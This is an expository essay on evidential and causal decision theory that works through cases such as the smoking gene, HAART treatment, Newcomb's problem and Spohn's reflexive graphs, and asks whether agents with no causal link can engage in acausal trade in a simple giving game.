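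A golfer wants a ball to leave the tee. If she swings, her club will hit the ball and deflect another player's stroke that would otherwise have hit it. A theory that counted only what she causes would imply that she should swing, because her swing would cause the ball to move, even though the ball will leave the tee whether or not she swings.

The conditionals must not run backwards, as in "if I bought the policy, I would have to be someone who looks after her health, so I would live longer". Van't Hoff argues that a difference between past and future can exclude such reasoning, so causal ideas are not needed. If that is right, even people who always agree with causal decision theorists about what to do could decide without any beliefs about causes. This would not help acausal trade, since the partner would still act the same way if the agent acted differently.

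### The smoking gene

Causal decision theorists often use the smoking gene example to show that conditional probabilities mislead. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, draws it as a diagram with arrows from the gene to both smoking and cancer, but none from smoking to cancer. For 2,000 people, Jeffrey's figures for a case of this kind, given in the last section, come out as follows.

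| | Smoke | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad form of the gene** | 540 people, 108 with cancer | 60 people, 12 with cancer |
| **Good form of the gene** | 700 people, 7 with cancer | 700 people, 7 with cancer |

As before, P(cancer | smoke) is 9.3% (115 of 1,240) and P(cancer | quit) is 2.5% (19 of 760).

The interventional probability P(B | do(A)) is the probability of B if something from outside makes A happen. To calculate it, one deletes every arrow that leads into A and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. Making somebody smoke does not change his genes, so he still has a 30% chance of having the bad form:

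P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%

The same sum gives 6.7% for P(cancer | do(quit)).

Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 unit and cancer is worth −100. With the conditional probabilities, smoking is worth 1 − 9.3 = −8.3 and quitting is worth −2.5, so the smoker should quit. With the interventional probabilities, smoking is worth −5.7 and quitting is worth −6.7, so he should keep smoking. Most philosophers on both sides think he should keep smoking, since quitting would deprive him of the pleasure without lowering his risk of cancer.

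The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that the smoker knows more than these calculations assume. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", the smoker can notice whether he has it. Suppose that everyone with the bad form and half the people with the good form have the craving, and that 90% of people with the craving smoke but only 10% of the others do. These assumptions reproduce the table exactly. Among people with the craving, the cancer rate is 9.8% for both smokers and quitters. Among people without it, the rate is 1% for both. The craving screens off smoking from cancer, which means that once someone knows whether he has the craving, learning that he smokes doesn't change the probability of cancer. Under EDT, he should then smoke.

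Vassend describes this as copying CDT by conditioning on the variable that creates the misleading correlation. But the smoker doesn't need to know that the craving is such a variable. He only has to take account of everything he knows about himself, which EDT requires anyway. The defence works only if he notices the craving and the gene affects his behaviour in no other way. If the gene also biased his reasoning in ways he couldn't detect, some of the correlation would remain, and under EDT it would still be a reason to quit.

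The tickle defence can also work against acausal trade. If an agent's inclination to give already provides all the evidence about its partner that its act could provide, then p equals q and EDT recommends keeping. This doesn't apply to exact copies, just as Jeffrey's urn argument didn't, because each copy's final act is still evidence about the other's as long as the outcome is open.

### A treatment given to the sickest patients

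Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, put a harder medical problem to defenders of EDT in forum discussions. HAART is a combination of drugs for HIV. Doctors give it to patients who are already very sick, so patients on HAART die more often than patients not on it. An agent that only compared the two death rates would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

In the full example, patients may receive the treatment twice. Chance determines who gets it the first time, and a doctor later decides who gets it the second time based on their vital signs. Underlying health affects both the vital signs and survival, but nobody has recorded it, so there is no tickle to condition on.

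Some invented figures show how misleading the records can be. Suppose that the doctor gives the second treatment to 90% of patients with poor vital signs and to 10% of those with good ones, and that the records show this:

| | Poor vital signs after the first stage | Deaths among those with poor signs | Deaths among those with good signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treated both times** | 40% | 30% | 5% |
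| **Untreated both times** | 60% | 45% | 10% |

The first column covers everyone who had the same first treatment, whatever the doctor did next. Of the patients treated both times, six in seven had poor signs, and 26% of the whole group died. Of those untreated both times, only one in seven had poor signs and 15% died, so the drug appears to cause deaths.

Holding vital signs fixed, as Cartwright's formula holds asthma fixed, is not quite right either. If half of each group had poor signs, 17.5% of treated patients and 27.5% of untreated ones would die, but this leaves out part of the benefit, because the first treatment works partly by improving vital signs. The correct calculation weights the death rates by the vital signs that each course of treatment produces:

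always treat: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

never treat: 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10% = 31%

Treatment halves the death rate. This method, called the g-formula, gives the right answer even though no one has measured underlying health. Shpitser objects that its justification is causal, and says that defenders of EDT who use it are practising CDT under another name.

Some participants replied that an agent following EDT should condition on *its own* act of giving the drug, which differs from the acts in the records. When it considers the first treatment, it has no information about the patient's health, so its choice is as unrelated to that health as the coin toss was. When it considers the second, it has seen the vital signs, and nothing else connects its choice with the patient's hidden health. Its conditional probabilities of death are therefore 15% and 31%, so it gives the drug.

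This reply seems right, but it assumes that new patients will respond as earlier patients with the same signs did, even though someone else now chooses the treatment for different reasons. Causal models exist largely to represent such assumptions. Can an evidentialist make them without thinking in terms of causes?

Paul Christiano's post *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* argues that a system that fits a causal diagram satisfies a complex set of statistical relationships, and that for an evidential decision theorist these relationships are all there is to causality, or at least all that matters for decisions. A commenter objected that different diagrams can fit the same statistics. For example, a chain of arrows from A to B to C predicts the same associations as a chain from C to B to A. The reply was that the diagrams predict different associations once they include the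 agent's decision.

A barometer's reading, for example, would correlate with air pressure in the same way whether the pressure moved the needle or the needle moved the pressure. But someone who considers pushing the needle with a finger doesn't expect the pressure to change. This expectation can itself be a conditional probability, on which the pressure is independent of the decision to push. In Christiano's view, an evidential agent whose statistical beliefs fit a causal structure will make the same choices as a causal agent who believes in that structure.

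An agent facing a copy of itself expects the copy's act to vary with its own, though neither act causes the other. These beliefs fit no causal structure that a causal theorist would accept, at least if the structure must explain every correlation by arrows leading out of the decision. EDT and CDT disagree in this case even if they agree in medical cases.

Shpitser's example therefore shows that counting deaths is a poor way to find the probabilities EDT needs, and it may also show that EDT gives too little guidance on finding them. It does not show that a doctor who relied on the raw death rates would have made no decision. Shpitser adds that the wrong choice means jail for malpractice, which suggests that the doctor does face a decision.

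### When doing nothing is best

Vassend's own argument against EDT uses the example of a computer that works well but freezes now and then, rather than hidden genes or sick patients. There is no repair shop nearby, and the owner knows nothing about computers. He should clearly leave it alone, because leaving it alone will not change how it behaves and tinkering will probably make it worse.

To see why this is a problem for EDT, imagine a machine with two hidden switches. The first is equally likely to be up or down. The second follows it correctly nine times in ten, and the machine works when the two match. Left alone, the machine has a 90% chance of working. If the owner forces the second switch into either position, it no longer follows the first, and the chance drops to 50%. Two claims look obviously true:

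- The probability that the machine works is the same on the supposition that the owner leaves it alone and goes to the cinema.
- The probability that it works is lower on the supposition that he forces the switch, whichever way he sets it.

In CDT both claims hold, because supposing that one interferes changes the diagram, while supposing that one goes to the cinema does not. In EDT, supposing an act only means conditioning on it within one set of probabilities, so the overall probability that the machine works must be an average of its probabilities given each act. The probability given going to the cinema cannot equal that average if the probability given every other act is lower, because the average would then be lower than itself. Vassend shows that the two claims conflict in EDT even if agents have no probabilities for their own acts, provided their beliefs are consistent with having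 some.

(There is one exception. An agent with no chance at all of interfering could accept both claims, because the average would then depend only on what happens if it goes to the cinema.)

An evidentialist can point out that EDT never uses the overall probability. It compares 90% given the cinema with 50% given each way of forcing the switch, and recommends leaving the machine alone. Vassend replies that people often lack such numbers and reach the right choice by reasoning from the two claims, so a theory of rational action should be able to represent that inference.

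He also thinks the evidentialist has to form beliefs in a strange order. If a computer has failed about once every three weeks, its owner would naturally put the chance of a trouble-free week at two thirds before thinking about what he will do. But if there is a 10% chance that he will tinker with it, and tinkering would reduce the chance of a trouble-free week to one third, the overall probability is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. The owner can't calculate this without first estimating how likely he is to tinker.

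But the record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it is an estimate of how well the computer works given that the owner leaves it alone, which is what EDT needs. This does mean that learning he will not tinker is slightly good news about the computer, as it would be for anyone who knew he was bad at repairs.

Vassend has another worry, which is harder to dismiss. If evidentialists may get their conditional probabilities by any method they like, they can copy the interventional ones, and their dispute with CDT becomes empty. Evidentialists therefore need an account of which methods count as evidential. Relying on the record of untouched weeks seems a fair candidate, but not every case will have such a record.

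If Vassend is right, EDT's explanation of the decision is flawed, but someone who leaves the computer alone for evidential reasons has still decided to do so. The example also counts against objecting to acausal trade on the ground that an option must influence the outcome the agent hopes for. The owner's best option has no influence on whether the computer works.

### Whether an act is an intervention

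Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced and depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. According to the post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, they propose that everyone use Jeffrey's formula, which weights outcomes by their conditional probabilities, and they hold that the two camps do not really disagree about rational choice.

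An intervention makes a variable independent of its usual causes. People who take a pill because an experimenter pays them to are no more worried about their health than people in the control group, so taking the pill is not evidence of how worried they are. If the smoker sees his choice as an intervention, his probability of cancer is 6.7% whether he smokes or quits, and by Jeffrey's formula he should smoke. If he sees himself as one of the 2,000 people in the table, the probability is 9.3% if he smokes and 2.5% if he quits, so by the same formula he should quit.

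Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that the proposal takes no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening. He also argues that the proposal isn't general enough, because an agent may reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening, and there is more than one way of failing to intervene.

For two copies of one program, the proposal seems to favour giving. If a technician set one machine's output to "give", that would be an intervention, and it would not affect the other machine. A copy that arrives at "give" by running its program cannot accurately describe itself as intervening, because the same program and input are producing an answer on the other machine. A causal decision theorist may answer that the copy ought to evaluate its options *as if* it were intervening, wherever its act comes from. But that is a claim about how to choose, so the two camps do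 have a normative disagreement after all.

Arif Ahmed, who devised the bets on determinism in the last section, argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that CDT is mistaken to consider the effects of a contemplated act but not its causes. Ignoring the causes gives a sensible result for the smoker, whose genes are the same whatever he does, but in Ahmed's bets it leaves out what the agent most needs to know. Two copies playing the giving game resemble Ahmed's bettor at least in this respect, since what caused one copy's act also caused the other's.

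Franz Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* makes the line between causal and conditional reasoning less sharp by showing how to write interventional probabilities as conditional ones. His causal models are sets of equations with no loops, and each equation determines one variable from its direct causes. He assigns probabilities to all combinations of values, including those that break the equations. Conditioning on the combinations that obey every equation gives the ordinary probabilities. To represent an intervention that makes someone smoke, he deletes the equation for smoking and conditions on the combinations in which the person smokes and the remaining equations hold. This gives the probabilities given do(smoke).

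So the smoker's 6.7% is also a conditional probability. The condition is roughly "things are as they would be if an intervention made him smoke", which is more than "he smokes". Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT in which agents use their total evidence. That evidence normally includes the information that the agent alone brings about the act.

Calculating the 6.7% still requires causal knowledge. Huber notes that the condition is defined only relative to a causal model, so one cannot state it without the equations. Nor does he show that P(B | do(A)) equals P(B | A). In the giving game, an agent that conditions on an intervention will still think its partner equally likely to give, whatever the agent does. Another version of the note, *Intervening is Conditioning*, makes the milder claim that post-intervention probabilities "can be considered to be certain conditional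 probabilities".

### Why "no" is still an answer

Causal decision theorists conclude that the agent in the giving game should keep. They reach this verdict in the ordinary way, by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of a state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this gives causal expected utility if the states must be causally independent of the acts, and evidential expected utility if they must be probabilistically independent of them. The partner's act is causally independent of the agent's, so causal decision theorists can treat it as a state, much as they would treat the weather.

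The absence of a causal link, which premise (3) presents as an obstacle to deciding, therefore allows CDT to apply in this simple way. Knowing that there is no link is also causal knowledge. An agent in the giving game knows that it will lose 1 unit by giving and that its act will not affect what its partner does, so it would have all the causal knowledge it needed even if deciding required such knowledge.

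The verdict "don't give" is different from the claim that there is nothing to decide, although neither leads to a trade. Suppose that someone in the agent's own universe offers 2 units to any agent that gives. CDT now recommends giving, which is better by 1 whatever the partner does, because the offer changed the payoffs the agent compares. Offering money to the man who slipped off a ladder couldn't change where he lands, because he isn't choosing where to land.

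Causal theorists who, like Joyce, use such cases as counterexamples to EDT must also count them as decisions, because EDT's recommendation can be wrong only if the agent has a choice to make.

Objectors can fairly criticize the way people sometimes describe an acausal trade, as if an agent chose between a world where both agents give and a world where neither does. On a causal view, no single agent has that choice, because it controls only one of the two acts. It therefore can't settle whether the two agents trade. This may be what some objectors have in mind, but the agent still has to decide whether to give.

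A causal theorist would have better grounds for the stronger claim if the agent lost nothing by giving. The agent would then expect 3r from either act, where r is the probability that its partner gives, and its choice would have no causal effect on anything it cares about. Someone who thinks a decision needs something at stake, and who counts only causal effects as stakes, could say that this agent faces no decision. Standard CDT implies only that the options are tied, while under EDT giving is better whenever p is greater than q. If the agent loses even a hundredth of a unit by giving, keeping is the better option under CDT.

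## Whether a link between separated agents can count as causal

Premise (3) of the objection, that the partners in an acausal trade have no causal link, is true if a causal link requires a signal or some other physical process running from one agent to the other. But philosophers disagree about what causation is, and on some accounts the partner's act could be an effect of the agent's. This could change what CDT recommends. An agent who follows CDT keeps its unit only because it uses the same probability, r, that the partner will give, whether it is evaluating giving or keeping. If giving caused the partner to give, the agent would have to use p for giving and q for keeping. CDT would then recommend giving whenever p − q is greater than 1/3, just as EDT does.

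### Causes as means to an end

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that our notions of cause and effect are tied to our ability to intervene in the world as agents. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) sums up Price's version of this agency theory: B is an effect of A if, from an agent's perspective, doing A is a means of bringing about B. Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. On a familiar view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in standard conditions, and they similarly explained the concept of a cause in terms of what agents can do. The theory also has to cover causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the continental plate movements that cause earthquakes. Menzies and Price answered that these cases resemble, in their intrinsic features, cases that agents can manipulate.

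Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner" but apply it to each other, and neither side is wrong. Price thinks that agents who experienced time in the opposite direction to us would similarly disagree with us about which of two events was the cause. The comparison fits separated traders fairly well. If each agent's act varies with the other's, each could regard the other's act as an effect of its own. This sounds absurd if causation is a one-way relation that is the same from every standpoint, but less so if it depends on standpoint, as being a foreigner does.

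It is less clear that the theory makes a distant partner's act an effect. Price describes a deliberating agent as distinguishing what it takes itself to control, directly or indirectly, from what it holds fixed. It must hold fixed anything it could find out before choosing. A copy in the giving game can't find out the other copy's answer without learning its own, so this rule doesn't require it to hold the other's act fixed, but it doesn't require it to treat that act as under its control either. Price says that people hold the behaviour of distant strangers fixed by default. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in another city, even though the patient would have lived if the stranger had turned up with some. The default can change with the context, but a partner in another universe is far more distant than a stranger in another city.

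### A dilemma for causal decision theorists

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, use this view of causation to argue against CDT. Their example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who published it in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it, although each envelope's contents are settled before he speaks. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for every "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist will say that he should save his money, since he will be tuppence better off whatever the envelope contains.

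Dummett at first called the link "quasi-causal", because he thought a cause must start a process that leads to its effect. By 1964 he was willing to speak of backwards causality. If the link counts as causal in this sense, CDT itself recommends paying for the "Click!".

A causal decision theorist who rejects the usage has to explain what is wrong with it. She might rely on a criterion that doesn't mention rationality, for example, that causes never come after their effects. Price and Liu then ask why a rule for acting should respect this criterion in a case where people who ignore it reliably do better. Or she might accept that causes are, by definition, what it makes sense to use as means. But then she can't cite the causal facts to show that paying is irrational, because she can't know those facts until she knows whether paying is rational.

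She could instead argue that if the man had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill. Price and Liu reply that this is as disputed as the causal claim, because someone who believes that saying "Click!" prevents bills will say that there *would* have been a bill.

Agency theorists judge whether a correlation is causal by how people fare when they act on it. In the smoking gene example, people who quit to lower their chance of cancer get cancer as often as smokers do, so even on the agency theory quitting does not prevent it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, everyone agrees that one-boxers end up richer.

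In the giving game, the test is whether agents who give *in the hope that their partners will do likewise* have partners who give more often. Copies of one program pass because their acts always match, so on the agency theory CDT recommends giving. Agents that resemble each other less closely may fail. Suppose that p is 0.8 and q is 0.3 across a whole population because generous agents tend to have generous partners. Suppose also that among agents who have reasoned about trade, partners give 60% of the time whatever the agent does. For those agents, giving is worth 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and keeping is worth 1.8.

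If nobody can ever see what the partners did, nobody can carry out the test. Price and Liu accept that in some cases it may be unclear who gets rich, and say only that such cases are not counterexamples to their approach. So in a fully acausal trade, the agency theory may leave premise (3) undecided.

### The objectivist answer

The philosopher James Woodward also connects causation with manipulation, but he defines an intervention without reference to human agents. In a passage that Price quotes, Woodward grants that we formed the notion of causation because we can manipulate things. But he considers it part of this notion that causal relationships would hold even if we could not manipulate things, had different beliefs or did not exist. He calls any other view "magical", since it implies that our interests and beliefs can create connections between means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia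 of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* likewise argues that free action cannot play the central role that agency theories give it, and that the notion of an intervention is better suited to that role. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) objects that our experience as agents cannot fully explain when we use causal language.

Under Woodward's approach, neither copy's act causes the other's, because the technician from the last section set one copy's output without changing the other's. A technician who rewrites the program before it is copied changes both outputs, so the program is a cause of both. Premise (3) is then true if it means that neither partner's act causes the other's, although the two acts have a common cause.

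This account describes the causal facts more clearly than the agency theory does, but it does not answer Price and Liu's question. A causal decision theorist may want a copy to choose as if a technician had set its output. She can say that this is a basic principle of rational choice and that every theory needs some basic principles. Price and Liu's dilemma shows that she has no deeper justification for the principle, but not that it is false.

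The agency theory has its own problem as a guide to action. An agent who doesn't know whether to give can't decide by asking whether giving would cause its partner to give, because under the theory the answer depends on whether giving is a good way to get the partner to give. Price and Liu accept that CDT can't tell anyone what to do in disputed cases. Calling the link causal therefore adds nothing to any reason the agent already had for giving.

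### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Wolfgang Spohn, a convinced two-boxer for decades, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even without changing their view of causation. He says the usual causal graph of the problem contains the act, the prediction and the money but omits the *decision*, which he treats as a mental state that causes the act and may come well before it. He calls a graph that includes the decision reflexive.

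| Graph | Arrows | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | act → money ← prediction | Two boxes |
| **Reflexive** | decision → act, decision → prediction, act → money ← prediction | One box |
| **Reflexive, with the decision removed again** | act → prediction, act → money ← prediction | One box |

Every arrow in the reflexive graph stands for an ordinary causal link. The agent's resolve to take one box causes her to take it. It also causes the predictor, who can detect her resolve, to put the million in that box. If she counts all the effects of her resolve, as CDT tells her to, she should resolve to take one box.

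The bottom row shows the same situation without the decision. Spohn calls its arrow from the act to the prediction a "shadow arrow". The arrow records only that the act and the prediction have a common cause, although it looks like backwards causation. Spohn deliberately departs here from his usual rule, which would run the arrow from the earlier event to the later one. Causal decision theorists delete arrows that lead into the agent's act, so under the usual rule the connection would disappear. Spohn argues that it shouldn't matter which of the decision's effects happens first, so he makes the arrow start from the act.

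A common cause further back would not have this result. In Ellery Eells's graph, an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. Once an agent knows her decision, that decision screens off her act from the prediction, so she should take both boxes. Spohn makes the same distinction with smokers. In the smoking gene example, giving up smoking is pointless. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

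One obvious objection is that someone facing Newcomb's boxes seems to decide only once she is standing in front of them, after the prediction has been made. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to people's settled belief that no polar bears live in the wild in Africa, which they hold without ever having thought about it. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) needs a weaker assumption. Its graph has an arrow from the agent's *decision theory* to the prediction, because the predictor may be able to observe things that the theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity.

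In the giving game, what Spohn's argument implies depends on whether the agent decides before or after the copying. Suppose a program resolves to give in games like this one, and someone then copies it:

my payoff ← my act ← **decision** → partner's act → my payoff

The decision causes both acts. Deciding to give is worth 2 units and deciding to keep is worth 0, so CDT recommends giving. If the copying were unreliable, so that the partner gave with probability 0.8 after a decision to give and 0.3 after a decision to keep, deciding to give would be worth 1.4 units and deciding to keep would be worth 0.9.

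Now suppose the copying comes first, and each copy makes its own decision:

my act ← **my decision** ← program → partner's decision → partner's act

No path of arrows leads from my decision to my partner's act. This is the pattern that Eells described, so keeping is better by 1 unit whatever the partner does. Strangers in separate universes have no such path between them either, and they may not even share a cause, as these copies share the program.

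Spohn's argument therefore supports a trade only if the traders were committed to it before they were separated. CDT could already recommend a deal that an agent arranged while it could still influence both sides. Spohn adds that the agent may have committed itself without noticing. But if it deliberates after the separation and finds no such commitment, it is too late to make one that its partner will share. If it does find one, Jeffrey might say that it has learned what it was going to do rather than made up its mind.

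### Letting the agent learn extra arrows

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *ACDT*, short for "(a)causal decision theory", proposes a more flexible causal agent. Like an ordinary causal agent, it deletes the arrows into its decision, but it then considers adding arrows from its decision to anything else in the graph. It works out which graph best represents its situation and chooses as CDT would in that graph. It makes no assumption about whether an added arrow represents backwards causation or something else, such as a predictor's skill.

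Suppose that this agent has already played the giving game 20 times with partners of a certain type, and has seen the results. It gave ten times, and the partner gave in eight of those games. It kept ten times, and the partner gave in three. Without an arrow between the acts, the agent needs a single probability of the partner giving, and the best fit is 11/20, or 0.55. With an arrow, the best fit is p = 0.8 and q = 0.3. The probabilities of getting exactly this record are then

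no arrow: 0.55¹¹ × 0.45⁹ ≈ 0.0000011

arrow: 0.8⁸ × 0.2² × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.0000149

The graph with the arrow fits about 14 times better, though a careful agent would discount this advantage somewhat, because a graph with more adjustable numbers can always fit at least as well. If the agent adopts the graph with the arrow, giving is worth 1.4 units and keeping 0.9, so it gives. On the usual graph, giving would be worth 0.65 and keeping 1.65.

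According to the post, an agent playing against its own copy would also learn that the two always choose alike, and would cooperate, even though it can't formalise the idea that they are identical. This depends on how the agent experiments. If both copies use the same program to choose what to try, their acts will always match, but if each tosses its own coin, their acts will match only about half the time and the agent will find no link in its record. An agent that randomises to rule out coincidences could therefore remove the dependence it is looking for.

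CDT with the extra arrows can still recommend a different choice from EDT. Armstrong considers a woman who hears a rumour that termites have done a million dollars' worth of damage to her house. An honest predictor that knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask her for 1,000 dollars. It sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or the house is infested and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be a sure sign that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But people disposed to pay have termites as often as anyone else, and differ only in when they receive the letter. According to the post, after enough such cases a CDT agent with the extra arrows would learn that an arrow from paying to termites does not improve its predictions, and would refuse to pay.

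An agent gets no feedback from fully acausal trade, so it has nothing to learn from. Armstrong compares this to a Newcomb problem in which the agent never sees the money and never finds out whether the predictor exists. The money may go to a charity, which may not exist either. The agent would first have to get used to predictors it could test, and then come to trust hypothetical arguments about cases it could never check. Whether it traded would depend on how it generalised, and Armstrong allows that reluctance to trade might be an advantage. A commenter on the post doubted that causality is so flexible, and thought he could more easily be convinced that an acausal decision theory is correct than that the causal structure is different.

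### A partner who simulates the agent

Sometimes the link may be causal in a sense that nobody disputes. Suppose the partner predicts the agent by running a detailed simulation of it, and gives if and only if the simulation gives. The simulation must be unable to tell that it is a simulation, or it might behave differently from the original. The agent therefore can't rule out that it is the simulation. If it is, its output will cause the partner's act by an ordinary physical process.

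Let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose for now that both the simulation and the original care only about how many units the original gets. If the agent is the simulation, giving causes the partner to give, and the original gains 3 units. If the agent is the original, the partner's act is out of its control and giving costs 1 unit. By causal reasoning, the expected advantage of giving is

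3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1

which is positive if s is greater than 1/4. With s = 1/2, giving is better by 1 unit, which is exactly the amount by which CDT favours keeping in the ordinary game.

The result depends on the simulation caring about the original. If each cares only about itself, as the payoffs of the giving game suggest, a simulation that is about to be switched off gains nothing from either choice. The original still loses 1 unit by giving, so with s = 1/2 giving is worse by half a unit and CDT recommends keeping. A decision theory is supposed to work with whatever values an agent has, and to say that the simulation should care about the original is to criticize its values.

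The argument also doesn't cover two copies playing against each other, since neither is simulating the other. A copy may be unsure which of the two it is, but either way, its act doesn't cause the other's. We could remove that uncertainty by giving one a blue hat and the other a red one. If the hats made little difference to how they reasoned, their choices would still nearly always match, and CDT would still recommend keeping. Some predictors might also use an agent's genes or records of similar agents instead of simulations. Anyone who thinks giving is right in these cases needs some other reason.

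The partner needs a reason for its policy too. If it follows CDT and is sure that nobody is simulating it, it will run the simulation, look at the result and keep its unit.

### What depends on the word "cause"

Price and Liu compare the dispute with one about chance. The philosopher David Lewis held that people should normally match their confidence in an event to its known chance. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin is about to land tails. Lewis and Ned Hall would both bet on tails. Lewis would make an exception to his rule and say the chance is still one half, while Hall would keep the rule and say the crystal ball shows that the chances are strange.

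Two people can disagree in the same harmless way about whether giving to a copy in the giving game causes the copy to give. Both think that giving is rational, one because it has this effect and the other although it doesn't, so they both give. Dummett's change of mind between 1954 and 1964 was of this kind. He later said that the question was "Is there any sense in doing this thing?" and that what to call a cause was beside the point.

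A causal decision theorist who keeps her unit disagrees with both of them about more than words, since she acts differently. If everyone agreed to call the link causal, she would still keep her unit and say that she cares about the narrower relation that a technician's intervention would reveal. Giving her a reason to trade on her own terms requires changing the story, for example by having the agent decide before the copying or by having the partner run a simulation.

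The wider use of "cause" would make premise (3) false for some partners, but it would not help an agent that has no idea what p and q are. On the agency theory, the link is causal only if the partner's act varies with the agent's in a way the agent could use, so an agent that doesn't know whether the partner's act varies this way can't tell whether the link is causal.

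## Whether deciding requires conditional probabilities

The other half of premise (2) is that an agent needs conditional probabilities to compare its options. The causal decision theorist in the giving game doesn't need them, but her case is easy because keeping is better by 1 unit whatever her partner does. A general theory of decision in which no probability is conditional on an act is a stronger test of the premise.

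### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

The statistician Leonard Savage published such a theory in 1954. It starts with a set of states of the world and a set of outcomes, and treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. If the states in the giving game are "my partner gives" and "my partner keeps", then giving is the function that assigns 2 units to the first state and −1 to the second, and keeping is the function that assigns 3 and 0. The expected utility of an act f is

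EU(f) = Σ P(S) × u(f(S))

where the sum runs over the states. The same probabilities P(S) serve for every act. Savage derived them from preferences, by proving that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain constraints, such as transitivity, then some probability function and some utility function together reproduce its ranking.

The theory doesn't need conditional probabilities because it assumes that the states are independent of the acts. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* quotes Edward Elliott's remark that on the orthodox view this independence holds "by hypothesis". Anyone who applies the theory has to choose states for which the assumption is true. The student who decided not to study mistakenly treated "I pass" and "I fail" as states, although they depend on whether he studies. He could instead have used states such as "I pass only if I study" and "I pass either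 way".

In the giving game, choosing the states settles the answer in advance. If the partner's act is the state, it has the same probability r whatever the agent does, and keeping wins by 1. But someone could also take the states to be "our acts match" and "our acts differ":

| | Our acts match | Our acts differ |
|---|---|---|
| **I give** | 2 | −1 |
| **I keep** | 0 | 3 |

Let m be the probability of a match. Giving is now worth 3m − 1 and keeping is worth 3 − 3m, so giving is better whenever m is above 2/3. The game and the payoffs are unchanged, and neither calculation uses a conditional probability.

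A causal decision theorist will reject the second table because, once the partner's act is fixed, the agent's own act determines whether the two match. An evidential decision theorist will accept it if a match is equally probable whichever act the agent performs, as it is when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. Savage's formula can't settle this disagreement. So an agent can decide using only unconditional probabilities, but whoever sets up the problem needs a view about whether the states depend on the acts.

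Jeffrey's theory does not need this assumption. In *The Logic of Decision*, acts are propositions, such as "I give", and one probability function covers them along with "my partner gives" and every other proposition the agent has views about. The value of a proposition is a conditional expectation, the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. This applies to propositions the agent can't make true as well as to its acts.

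Suppose that p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and the agent thinks it 60% likely that it will give. Then "I give" has a value of 1.4, as before. "My partner gives" also has a value, which is 2.2, because if the partner gives, there is an 80% chance that the agent gives and ends up with 2 units, and a 20% chance that it keeps and ends up with 3. The agent would rather learn that its partner gives than that it gives itself, but only its own giving is an option. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives conditional probabilities a central role, and it seems to require the agent's 60% probability for its own act as well.

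### Two ways of supposing that one gives

Both EDT and the standard versions of CDT fit the general formula from the first section, in which an agent evaluates an act by supposing that it performs the act. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* credits this unification to James Joyce and describes the main kinds of supposition.

Conditioning is the evidential kind. The agent discards every possibility in which it doesn't perform the act and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Imaging is a causal kind. The agent first divides the possibilities according to hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts. Within each hypothesis, it moves all the probability onto the possibilities in which it performs the act. No probability crosses from one hypothesis to another, so

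P_A(X) = Σ P(K) × P(X | A and K)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses K. In the giving game there are just two, that the partner gives and that the partner keeps, since the agent's act influences neither. With the same figures as above, the two procedures give these results:

| | Before supposing | Conditioning on giving | Imaging on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both give** | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
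| **Only I give** | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Only my partner gives** | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both keep** | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning makes giving worth 1.4 units and imaging makes it worth 0.8. For keeping, the figures are 0.9 and 1.8.

The imaging formula also contains a conditional probability, P(X | A and K). In this game it is always 0 or 1, because the agent's act and the hypothesis together determine everything that matters. In games where they leave something to chance, a causal decision theorist who uses this formula needs conditional probabilities as well. Stalnaker's version of CDT uses the probabilities of "if I did A, then S would obtain" instead of conditional probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce proved a theorem in 1999 that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences and yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how the probabilities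 in its formula are interpreted. Premise (2) thus makes one way of supposing, or perhaps two, a requirement for deciding.

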